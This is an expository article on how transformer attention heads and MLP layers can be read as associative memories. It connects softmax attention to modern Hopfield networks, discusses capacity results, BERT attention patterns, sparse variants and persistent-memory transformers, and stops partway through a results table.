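# Attention and MLP layers as associative memories

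## The two sublayers and the division of labour assigned to them

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The network is a stack of blocks, each with two sublayers: attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward layer). Researchers often say that attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP stores and transforms it. Other research describes both sublayers as associative memories, which return a value when given a key or something close to it. The block's formulas show where these two descriptions agree and where they differ.

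### The transformer block

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 2017 English–German translation system by Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a learned vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, with $d = 512$ in that system. The system also added to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position, so that the network could use word order.

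From there on the model carries one running vector per position through all the blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each sublayer takes the stream as its input and adds its output back in:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_t)_t, \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t)$$

At any depth, the vector at position $t$ is the sum of the original embedding and every sublayer output so far. What one sublayer adds stays available to all later ones unless one of them subtracts it. (Real models also rescale these vectors at each sublayer, a step called layer normalisation, which the formulas here omit.) After the last block, an unembedding matrix takes the inner product of the final vector with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these inner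 products into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all.

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, eight of them in the 2017 model. Each head has four trained matrices. Three of them produce a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ for the position that the head is updating, and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V x_s$ for every position $s$ up to and including $t$. The head compares the query with each key, turns the comparisons into weights, averages the values with those weights and passes the average through the fourth matrix:

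$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_t = W_O \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. If the scaled inner products for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the inner products from growing with the dimension. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large inner products make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from. The sums stop at $t$ because a model that predicts the next token must not see that token in advance.

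Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The comparison of query and key is $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the key-query matrix. Similarly, $W_V$ and $W_O$ combine into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the output-value matrix. The key-query matrix sets where a head attends, and the output-value matrix sets what it writes when it attends there. To illustrate this separation, they imagine running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the whole second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

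The MLP has a simpler formula, here in the notation of Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_t) = V^\top \sigma(W x_t)$$

Both $W$ and $V$ have $m$ rows of length $d$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (This $V$ is the MLP's second matrix, not attention's value matrix $W_V$.) The width $m$ is typically four times $d$, which gives the MLP $8d^2$ parameters and attention $4d^2$, so the MLP has two-thirds of the block's parameters. With the 2017 dimensions, the MLP has about 2.1 million parameters and attention has 1.05 million.

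### Moving and storing

Elhage and colleagues write, "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." A head reads information from one token's residual stream and adds it to another's. Their main example is the induction head, a mechanism built from two attention layers. If "a b" appeared earlier in a text, the mechanism predicts b after the next a. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. At the current a, a head in the later layer attends to a position that received information about an earlier a. The token at that position is b, and the head raises the probability of b. Quanta Magazine's (2022) account of this work for general readers described the ability to move information to other places in the context as unique to attention heads.

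The same paper is a poor source for the MLP half of the division. Its models have at most two layers and no MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues write that they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. The idea that MLPs store a model's knowledge comes more from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who interpret the rows of the two MLP matrices as keys and values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and from later experiments that locate and edit facts in MLP weights. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) cites both and states that most of a model's trained facts seem to be in the MLP parameters.

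Other writers describe the MLP's role differently. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as carrying information across residual streams, and MLPs as computing within a single stream, where they combine and enrich what the heads have brought. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook-like summary that MLPs transform each token's representation. This claim is separate from the claim that MLPs store facts, although the usual slogan combines them, because an MLP could transform what attention delivers without storing any facts about the world.

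Some experimental evidence supports the transforming role. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) studies models that learn to predict the next bit of a sequence. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers presented 1,000 new sequences and trained simple classifiers to identify the sequence from the output of either sublayer. With MLP outputs, accuracy rose at first, levelled off well below 50 per cent and then declined as training continued. To explain this, they hypothesise that attention outputs preserve the identity of the sequence and that the MLP discards it in order to predict the next bit. The task is artificial, and the result concerns what the outputs contain, so it does not show where the weights store what the model has learned.

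The division is appealing because half of it follows directly from the formulas. The attention formula sums over positions, while the MLP formula uses only $x_t$. Without attention layers, a transformer's prediction at each position can depend only on the token there (and on the position, where the embedding encodes it), so the best the model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer can therefore use earlier text only through attention. Storage takes parameters, and the MLP layers have twice as many as the attention layers.

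But the parameter count is a much weaker argument than the missing sum. It shows only where facts could be stored, not what the parameters actually store. The attention formula also allows a head to change a vector as it moves it. The output-value matrix can map the vector for one token to the vector for a quite different one, and a matrix that does so has stored an association between the two.

### Keys, values and queries

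In an associative memory, the key is the vector that locates a stored item, the value is the vector that the memory returns, and the query is the vector that starts the search. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this to the index at the back of a book. A reader who wants to learn about whales has a word in mind (the query), finds the matching index entry (the key) and turns to the page to read the text (the value). The entry helps the reader find the page but contains no information about whales. The query need not match the key exactly, so a reader looking for "whaling" will probably stop at "whales" and still learn something.

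In vector form, the memory grades every key by its similarity to the query and returns a mixture of the values:

$$\hat v = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n$$

Here $\alpha_n$ is the weight of the $n$-th stored item. Gershman and colleagues define such a memory by two choices, a measure of similarity between query and key and a separation function, which widens the gap between good and mediocre matches so that the wrong values contribute less. An extreme separation function returns only the best match. This is ideal when queries are exact, but when they are noisy, a small disturbance can switch the answer to the wrong item. With a scaled inner product as the similarity measure and softmax as the separation function, the memory is the attention formula above.

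The MLP has almost the same form. Its output $V^\top\sigma(Wx)$ equals $\sum_i \sigma(w_i^\top x)\,v_i$, where the input $x$ acts as the query, each row $w_i$ of $W$ as a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ as a value. Unlike attention weights, the weights here need not add up to one, because $\sigma$ does not normalise them. The larger difference is that an attention head computes its keys and values from each text, while an MLP's are parameters that stay the same for every text.

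### Context memory and weight memory

The word "memory" therefore has two meanings in this literature. Context memory consists of the keys and values that attention computes from the tokens in the current input. Weight memory consists of associations stored in trained parameters. If a prompt says that a new colleague is called Ines Okafor and later asks for her surname, the answer has to come from context memory. If a prompt asks for the capital of France without having mentioned Paris, the answer has to come from weight memory.

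Context memory and weight memory differ in how items are added and how long they last. Reading a token adds its keys and values to context memory without changing any parameter. Software keeps them in the key-value cache and discards them when the input is finished. Weight memory fills slowly, through gradient descent on the training data, and normally stays fixed after training. Its contents are hard to list, but Gershman and colleagues summarise an exact result for a single linear layer. Each training step adds to the weight matrix a term built from that step's input and its error signal. Apart from the contribution of its initial weights, the trained layer therefore gives the same output as a memory that uses every past training input as a key and the error on it as the value.

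Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assign a different kind of memory to each sublayer in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, which they present more as a blog-style discussion than a formal paper. In their account, attention stores short-term associations from the context, and the MLP stores persistent ones from training. This division is a useful first approximation. It is fully accurate for the MLP, whose only keys and values are its parameters, but incomplete for attention. A head searches the context with a key-query matrix and writes with an output-value matrix. Both matrices are learned in training, and either may also store associations.

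The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues contain clear cases of attention heads that store associations in their weights. In one model, if "Israel" has occurred earlier in the text and the current token is "K", a head raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". The link between Israel and the name of its parliament need not appear in the context, because the head's matrices supply it. A single head that has learned both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also wrongly raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its output-value matrix ties "keep" to both "mind" and "bay" regardless of the word in between. Copying heads, by contrast, raise the probability of the token they attend to, so the content of the prediction comes from the context and the weights contribute little beyond the copying operation. By the measure Elhage and colleagues used,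 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying.

A model's weights can also store which tokens to look up when the answer itself is only in the context. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small models on strings of characters in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a string, but a new successor in the next string. When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer model with an induction head predicted the successor, after its first appearance, with over 99 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer model. The induction head was active only at those fixed triggers. When the researchers drew new triggers for each string, it was active at every repeated character. They take the selective behaviour as a sign of a "memory" in the attention layer.

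Some accounts of transformers as associative memories concern context memory, and others concern weight memory. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that softmax attention has the same form as the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a memory with continuous states. When they apply this to self-attention, the stored patterns are vectors computed from the current input, so the Hopfield reading concerns context memory. The paper's capacity results give the number of patterns a search can tell apart, not the number of facts a model retains from training. Bietti and colleagues and Nichani and colleagues study weight memory in small transformers. They treat trained matrices, including those in attention, as sums of stored pairs of embeddings, and Nichani and colleagues distinguish their work from the Hopfield research for this reason. The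 key-value reading of MLPs by Geva and colleagues also concerns weight memory, but only in the MLP sublayer.

This split is not mathematically necessary. Ramsauer and colleagues also propose layers whose stored patterns are learned parameters, so the same update rule retrieves from weight memory.

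## Attention as retrieval from a modern Hopfield network

The Hopfield network, the best-known associative memory, is 35 years older than the transformer. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), John Hopfield described a network of simple neurons that recovers a whole memory from any sufficiently large part of it. Later researchers changed the network's energy function so that it could store far more patterns, and Ramsauer and colleagues then replaced its binary states with continuous ones. The resulting network's update rule is the same as softmax attention, except for the treatment of the values.

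### From the 1982 network to steeper energies

Hopfield's network has $d$ neurons, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$, so its state is a vector $\xi$ of $d$ signs. The patterns to be remembered, $x_1,\dots,x_N$, are vectors of the same kind. (In this section $x_i$ is a stored pattern, not a residual-stream vector.) The network stores them by adding up their outer products in one matrix, $T = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and this matrix gives every state an energy:

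$$E(\xi) = -\tfrac12\,\xi^\top T\,\xi = -\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^\top \xi)^2$$

The neurons update one at a time, and each takes the sign that gives the lower energy. Since the energy never rises, the state settles in a local minimum. When retrieval succeeds, that minimum is the stored pattern closest to the starting state.

This works only for a small number of patterns. With random patterns and some tolerance for error, the limit is about $0.14d$. Beyond it, neighbouring patterns merge into minima that match none of them. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) attributes the problem to the quadratic energy, which falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern. If $d = 100$, a pattern identical to the state has an inner product of 100 with it and contributes 10,000 to the sum of squares. An unrelated random pattern typically has an inner product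 of about ±10 and contributes about 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns can together contribute as much as the right one.

Their remedy is to replace the square with a steeper function $F$:

$$E(\xi) = -\sum_{i=1}^N F(x_i^\top \xi)$$

With $F(z) = z^3$, the matching pattern in the example contributes a million and an unrelated one only about a thousand. Krotov and Hopfield call networks of this kind dense associative memories, also known as modern Hopfield networks. To estimate the capacity for $F(z) = z^n$, they start the network in a stored pattern and calculate how the energy changes when one neuron flips. The stored pattern itself raises the energy by about $2n\,d^{\,n-1}$, which keeps the neuron stable. The other stored patterns add crosstalk, a random error whose typical size grows as $\sqrt{N d^{\,n-1}}$. The neuron remains stable as long as the energy increase from the stored pattern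 is several times the crosstalk, so the number of patterns can grow in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$. If each neuron's probability of being unstable must be at most 0.5 per cent, 100 neurons can store about 14 patterns with $n=2$ and nearly 500 with $n=3$.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, used the exponential function for $F$ and proved that the capacity grows exponentially with $d$. The number of patterns can approach $2^{d/2}$, but at that limit the network tolerates almost no errors in the query. If a fraction $\varrho$ of the query's signs are wrong, the network can store about $e^{\alpha d}$ patterns, where $\alpha$ must be below a bound that shrinks as $\varrho$ grows. The theorem concerns large $d$, but its formula illustrates the trade-off at $d = 100$: about $10^{15}$ patterns with a perfect query, 100 million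 with a tenth of the signs wrong, and 700 with a quarter wrong. When the theorem's conditions hold, updating each neuron once is very likely to recover the pattern.

### The log-sum-exp energy and its update

A network of signs is of little use inside a deep learning model, because gradient descent needs functions with useful derivatives. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore let the state and the patterns be any real vectors. They took the logarithm of the exponential sum and added a quadratic term, which stops the state from growing without limit:

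$$E(\xi) = -\frac1\beta \log\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(\beta\, x_i^\top\xi) + \tfrac12\,\xi^\top\xi + C$$

The constant $C$ does not affect where the minima lie. The positive number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how sharply the energy distinguishes between patterns. Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns. Differentiating the logarithm produces a softmax, so the gradient is

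$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that $\xi$ equals the second term. The update rule sets the state to that term:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

This is a gradient step of size one, and it never raises the energy, although fixed-size steps can overshoot in general. The log-sum-exp term, with its minus sign, is concave, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with this tangent gives a function that is never below the energy and equals it at the current state. The update moves to the minimum of this function, so the energy there can be no higher than before. Ramsauer and colleagues use this argument, known as the concave-convex procedure, to prove that repeated updates approach stationary points of the energy, which may be minima or saddle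 points.

Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, object that taking the logarithm is a heuristic step that obscures the link with the earlier networks. They derive the same energy from a network of feature neurons, which hold the state, and memory neurons, one for each stored pattern. A softmax over the memory neurons weights the patterns they send back to the feature neurons. If the memory neurons react much faster than the feature neurons, the state moves continuously towards $X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top\xi)$ (with $\beta = 1$), and a single time step of the right length gives the update above.

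The correspondence with an attention head is as follows.

| Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|
| stored patterns $x_i$, the columns of $X$ | keys $k_s$ of the positions the head can see |
| state $\xi$ | query $q_t$ |
| inverse temperature $\beta$ | $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ |
| $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top\xi)$ | attention weights $a_{ts}$ |
| one update | one pass through the layer |
| value matrix, applied to the result | values $v_s$, averaged with the same weights |

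In the last row, the Hopfield update returns an average of keys, whereas attention returns an average of values. Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the retrieved vector by a value matrix to get values, which makes each value a linear function of its key. To reach the transformer's formula, they then apply the value matrix directly to the original input vectors, as in an ordinary attention layer.

A small example shows what $\beta$ does. Let the stored patterns be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and let the query be $(0.9, 0.3)$. The query's inner products with the patterns are 0.9, 0.3 and $-0.9$, so the first pattern is the best match.

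| $\beta$ | Weights | Result of one update | Result of many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | (0.49, 0.32) | (0, 0.44) |
| 10 | 0.998, 0.002, below 0.001 | (0.998, 0.002) | very close to (1, 0) |

At $\beta = 10$ the network returns the first pattern almost exactly, and further updates barely change the result. At $\beta = 1$ it returns a blend, and further updates move the state away from the best match, to the same point near the average of all three patterns for every query.

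In a transformer, $\beta$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 0.125 for 64-dimensional keys. A head can still learn to retrieve one pattern rather than a blend, because the weights depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the inner products. Trained matrices that make the queries ten times larger have the same effect on the weights as making $\beta$ ten times larger.

### Capacity and one-step retrieval

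For continuous patterns, "stored" has a looser meaning than for binary ones. Ramsauer and colleagues draw a sphere around each pattern and count the pattern as stored if every state in the sphere converges to a single fixed point there, provided that the spheres do not overlap. The fixed point need not be the pattern itself. How close it comes depends on the pattern's separation, the gap between its inner product with itself and its largest inner product with any other pattern:

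$$\Delta_i = x_i^\top x_i - \max_{j\neq i} x_i^\top x_j$$

Let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern, and let $\rho$ be the distance of either the query or the fixed point from $x_i$, whichever is larger. After one update the error is at most

$$\|\xi^{\text{new}} - x_i\| \le 2(N-1)M\exp\!\big(-\beta(\Delta_i - 2\rho M)\big)$$

A related bound applies to the distance from the fixed point. Both bounds shrink exponentially as the separation grows, which is what retrieving a pattern in one step means here. In the worked example, every pattern has a separation of 1 and the query lies about 0.32 from the first pattern. With $\beta = 10$, the bound is 0.10 and the actual error is only 0.0035. The bound is uninformative at $\beta = 1$ because it exceeds 2.7, while no two patterns are more than 2 apart.

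The capacity theorem concerns random patterns on a sphere of radius $r\sqrt{d-1}$. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least $\sqrt{p}\,c^{(d-1)/4}$ of them, where $c$ depends on $\beta$, $r$, $p$ and $d$. For $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, Ramsauer and colleagues give $c \approx 3.15$ when $d = 20$ and $r = 3$, and $c \approx 1.37$ when $d = 75$ and $r = 1$. The formula then guarantees only 7 patterns in the first case and 10 in the second. The bound's rapid growth with $d$ matters more than these small values. With $r = 3$ and $d = 65$, it guarantees about 2.2 million patterns.

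This growth matters for attention because the tokens a head has to search far outnumber the dimensions of its keys. The original BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, uses keys of length 64 and reads up to 512 tokens. By the rule for the 1982 network, 64 dimensions would be enough for about nine patterns. The theorem does not apply directly to BERT, though, because the keys of a real text are not random. Two occurrences of the same word may have very similar keys, which are then poorly separated whatever the dimension.

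Exponential capacity means that the number of patterns a query can tell apart grows exponentially with their dimension $d$, not that the patterns are compressed. The 1982 network keeps all its patterns in one $d\times d$ matrix, whose size does not depend on how many there are. The modern network needs the whole list $X$, and each further pattern adds $d$ numbers to it. A transformer's key-value cache likewise grows with every token. Krotov and Hopfield point out in their 2020 paper that the number of memories cannot exceed the number of memory neurons, and that the larger capacity comes from additional connections, each of which holds no more information than before. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) states that the capacity of the usual designs is at most linear in the number of hidden neurons, and proposes a network without this limit.

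"Capacity" may refer to retrieving one pattern or all of them. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, define one threshold below which the network almost certainly retrieves a randomly chosen pattern, and another below which it retrieves every pattern. The same distinction applies to the 1982 network, whose capacity for error-free retrieval is proportional to $d/\log d$. Requiring every pattern to be stable, rather than one given pattern, halves the constant.

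### Three kinds of fixed point, and BERT's heads

Where repeated updates end depends on how the patterns are arranged. A pattern that is well separated from the others has a fixed point close to it. If no pattern is well separated, all states converge to one global fixed point near the average of the patterns, as in the example with $\beta = 1$. Between these extremes, a group of similar patterns that stands apart from the rest has a shared fixed point, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state.

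Suppose the stored patterns are $(1, 0.1)$, $(1, -0.1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. With $\beta = 10$, a query near the first two converges to $(1, 0)$, halfway between them, where the third pattern has almost no weight and the first two are weighted equally. Queries closer to the first pattern converge to a different point from queries closer to the second only when $\beta$ exceeds roughly 100.

Ramsauer and colleagues used this scheme to sort the attention heads of pretrained BERT models into four classes. For each head, they counted the fewest attention weights needed to reach a total of 0.90 and took the median over many sequences. With 512 tokens, the classes, from broadest to narrowest, have medians of more than 256, 65 to 256, 17 to 64, and 16 or fewer. In the model they show in most detail, the broadest class dominated the first layer, and heads that averaged over 65 to 256 tokens were prominent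 in layers 3 to 5. The narrowest class was abundant in layers 6 to 8, and heads that averaged over 17 to 64 tokens were frequent in the last layers.

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT to see when these attention patterns form. After about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, many heads in its middle layers switched to the narrowest class as the loss dropped sharply, and they changed little afterwards. The researchers left open whether the switch was useful or a harmful artefact. Because the broadest heads seemed to depend very little on the content of the text, they proposed replacing them with fixed bell-shaped averages over positions. For BERT's dimensions, such a head needs about a ninety-fifth of the parameters that an ordinary head uses to compute its attention weights.

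These results date from 2020 and concern BERT, which reads text in both directions, unlike current models that predict the next token. The measurement only records how widely a head spreads its weights in one pass. No head ran until it reached a fixed point, so a head "in a metastable state" is one that averages over a moderate number of tokens. The counts still show that blending was common in BERT and that retrieving a single token was only one of the things its heads did.

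### How far the equivalence holds

The most common objection is that a Hopfield network repeats its update until the state settles, while an attention layer performs the update once. Krotov and Hopfield (2020) note that the rule is equivalent to attention "if applied once", and Hu, Yang and colleagues repeat the qualification in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023). Stacking layers does not repeat the same update, because each layer has its own matrices and computes new keys from residual streams that have changed since the previous layer. A transformer also adds the attention output to the old vector, whereas the Hopfield rule replaces the old vector. Because the attention output is a mixture of values, it needs further processing before it can serve as the next query. No single energy function has to decrease from layer to layer, although later designs such as the Energy Transformer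 impose one.

Ramsauer and colleagues argue that one update is enough when the patterns are well separated. This argument does not apply to a head that blends many tokens, because its first update may be far from the fixed point. Krotov and Hopfield had already used a single update in 2016 to classify handwritten digits with their own network. They fixed 784 neurons to the pixels of an image and updated the ten neurons for the digit classes just once. Used this way, the memory is equivalent to a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and $n = 2$ (with negative inputs set to zero) corresponds to the ReLU activation.

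Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, offer a better answer for that case. They prompt a model with clean samples from an unknown distribution, followed by one more sample with random noise added, and ask for the clean version of that last sample. The distribution changes with every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the clean samples. The answer may not be one of those samples, so exact retrieval of a stored pattern is the wrong goal.

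The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all candidate points, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy sample $\tilde x$. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a candidate $x$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\|x-\tilde x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. If all candidates have the same length, expanding the square leaves only one factor that differs between them, $\exp(x^\top\tilde x/\sigma^2)$. Normalising these weights gives a softmax with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. One attention step over the clean samples therefore approaches this estimate as the number of samples grows. Smart and colleagues argue that equal length is a plausible condition, because a common form of layer normalisation puts a transformer's vectors on a sphere, apart from learned scaling factors.

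This gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning in the earlier example. Suppose the true signal is one of the three stored patterns, each equally likely, and the query is a noisy copy. If the noise has variance 1, the blend $(0.49, 0.32)$ is the best estimate. Returning $(1,0)$ would treat the match as more certain than the query justifies, and iterating to $(0, 0.44)$ would discard the query. If the variance is 0.1, the best estimate is the nearly exact retrieval at $\beta = 10$.

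Smart and colleagues then trained one-layer attention models on three versions of the task, in which the clean samples came from a random subspace, a sphere or eight clusters. Each prompt contained 500 clean samples in 16 dimensions. The models started from random weights and came close to the lowest achievable error, and their combined matrices ended up close to multiples of the identity matrix. A layer whose combined matrices are multiples of the identity takes exactly one gradient step, of a particular size, on a Hopfield-type energy built from the prompt. In a two-dimensional example with strong noise, further steps made the estimate worse, because the state moved to a distant minimum that did not depend on the query.

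The subspace version also shows that a trained softmax layer may barely resemble a search for the closest match. The best estimate there is a sum of the samples weighted by their inner products with the query, without a softmax. The softmax model approximated this sum by learning a small $\beta$, at which the exponential is almost a straight line, and compensating with larger values.

This is strong evidence that a single step can be right, but the researchers chose the problems so that one layer could solve them. The models had no MLPs, and the samples were points in space instead of words. Smart and colleagues leave open whether several layers could solve harder tasks by taking several steps. For the heads of a large language model, the result removes an objection in principle but doesn't show that those heads denoise anything.

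The difference between keys and values is harder to reconcile with a Hopfield network. A classical Hopfield network takes a damaged pattern and returns a completed one, whereas an attention head can search by one property and return another, for instance by finding a name in the context and returning the person's job. Ramsauer and colleagues' formula allows for this only to the extent that the value can be computed from the key. In a transformer, a value may carry information that the key lacks, because separate matrices compute the two from the full residual-stream vector. The Hopfield theorems still apply to how the head selects positions, but they do not cover the accuracy of what it returns. When two tokens have nearly the same key, a small ambiguity in the search produces a large error in the output if their values are quite different, but no error if their values are the same.

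Attention also has no equivalent of a Hopfield network's slow accumulation of memories, because the patterns it stores change with every text. Smart and colleagues accept this and describe an energy landscape that depends on the context, with the clean samples in each prompt as its memories.

### Sparse variants

Softmax never gives any pattern a weight of exactly zero, so with several different patterns the result always contains a trace of the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues regard this as a weakness. In their view, spreading weight over many implausible patterns makes retrieval sensitive to noise. They replace softmax with sparsemax, which takes the scores $z = \beta X^\top \xi$, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero:

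$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)_i = \max(z_i - \tau(z),\, 0)$$

The threshold $\tau(z)$ is chosen so that the weights add up to one. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 0.1 and the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the third pattern drops out of the blend. Softmax gives weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. Hu and colleagues derive a matching energy and show that one update equals sparsemax attention, an existing alternative to softmax attention. They also prove a tighter bound on the retrieval error. In their experiments, the sparse network did better than the softmax version on data where only a few items mattered, and about as well on other data. Sparse weights could reduce computation, but the layer still has to compare every query with every key.

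Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, show that a family of sparse update rules can return a stored pattern exactly. For sparsemax, one update suffices if the query's inner product with the right pattern exceeds its inner product with every other pattern by at least $1/\beta$. In the example the gap is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, so sparsemax returns exactly $(1,0)$ for any $\beta$ of about 1.67 or more, while softmax only gets closer to it as $\beta$ grows. Santos and colleagues prove that capacity is still exponential when retrieval must be exact. They also construct networks that retrieve a set of $k$ patterns together, or favour patterns that are neighbours in a sequence.

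Exact retrieval is an improvement when the context contains one right answer, because traces of other tokens are then errors. When the query is ambiguous, the denoising results show that a blend may be the best answer, so discarding the less likely candidates can reduce accuracy. The sparse variants replace the softmax attention of standard transformers, so their guarantees do not extend to models that use softmax.

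### Retrieval as a way of moving information

The Hopfield account is compatible with describing attention as routing. The stored patterns belong to other positions in the text as well as the current one, and the head writes what it retrieves into the residual stream at the current position, so retrieval also moves information. When an induction head predicts b after a second a, the same weighted sum can be described as looking up what followed the first a or as copying b from an earlier position to the current one.

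The Hopfield account adds a condition for precise routing. A head can copy from one position without interference if that position's key is well separated from the others relative to $1/\beta$. Otherwise, it returns a mixture. The routing description alone gives no such condition because it takes the attention weights as given and describes only what information moves between positions under those weights.

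The Hopfield account of self-attention does not address the usual view that MLPs store what a model has learned. It starts from the keys and queries that the trained matrices produce, and its capacity theorems do not measure what those matrices store.

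## The MLP as retrieval from fixed keys

The key-value form of the MLP has one term for each hidden unit, or neuron, which is one of the $m$ numbers that the layer computes between its two matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma(w_i^\top x)\, v_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the unit's key, $v_i$ is its value, and the activation function $\sigma$ turns the inner product of key and input into a match score. Many models also have biases. A negative bias on a unit keeps its score near zero unless the inner product is large, and a bias on the output adds the same vector for every input.

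This reading of the MLP is as old as the transformer, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to Vaswani and colleagues. Any network with one hidden layer can be rewritten this way, whatever its units have learned, so the rewriting alone proves little about trained models. Evidence that MLPs work as memories has to come from experiments.

### Differences from an attention head

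| | Attention head | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | computed from the current text | parameters, the same for every text |
| Number of pairs | one per visible position | $m$, typically $4d$ |
| Match score | exponential of the scaled inner product | ReLU or a similar function |
| Normalised | yes, the weights add up to one | no |
| Heads | several, each with its own search | none, one search with the whole vector |

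The three patterns from the Hopfield example, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, can serve as keys for comparing softmax with ReLU. For the query $(0.9, 0.3)$, softmax with $\beta = 1$ gives weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. ReLU gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so the third item drops out. The query $(0,-1)$ matches none of the keys, so ReLU gives three zeros and the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so an attention head would still give the three items weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

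Without biases, doubling the query doubles all the ReLU scores and leaves their proportions the same, whereas softmax shifts more weight to the best match. Unlike an attention head, a ReLU memory therefore can't learn to search more sharply just by increasing the magnitude of its queries.

Some newer MLPs fit the scheme less neatly. In the widely used SwiGLU design, as Zhong and colleagues rewrite it, each unit has a second vector $g_i$, and its score is $(g_i^\top x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(w_i^\top x)$, where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The unit makes two comparisons instead of one, and when its score is negative, the layer subtracts the value. A mixture-of-experts layer divides the pairs into groups and searches only a few groups for each token.

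### Moving the fixed pairs into attention

If the two sublayers are so similar, one of them might be able to do the work of both. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, tested this by building a transformer without MLPs. They began by replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the biases, which turns an MLP into attention over a fixed list of learned vectors. They then added such a list to the attention layer itself. Each head has $N$ learned key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, alongside the pairs it computes from the text, and a single softmax covers both:

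$$\text{keys} = [\,k_1,\dots,k_t,\; m_1,\dots,m_N\,]$$

The persistent vectors $m_1,\dots,m_N$ are weight memory, and the other keys are context memory. Because the attention weights sum to one, a strong match in the context leaves less weight for the persistent vectors.

They compared this "all-attention" network with other transformers on text from Wikipedia. For the two character-level datasets, enwik8 and text8, they measured the average number of bits needed to encode the next character. For the word-level dataset, WikiText-103, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Lower is better for both measures.

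| Dataset | All-attention network | Comparison transformer |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small models | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
| enwik8, large models | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small models | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
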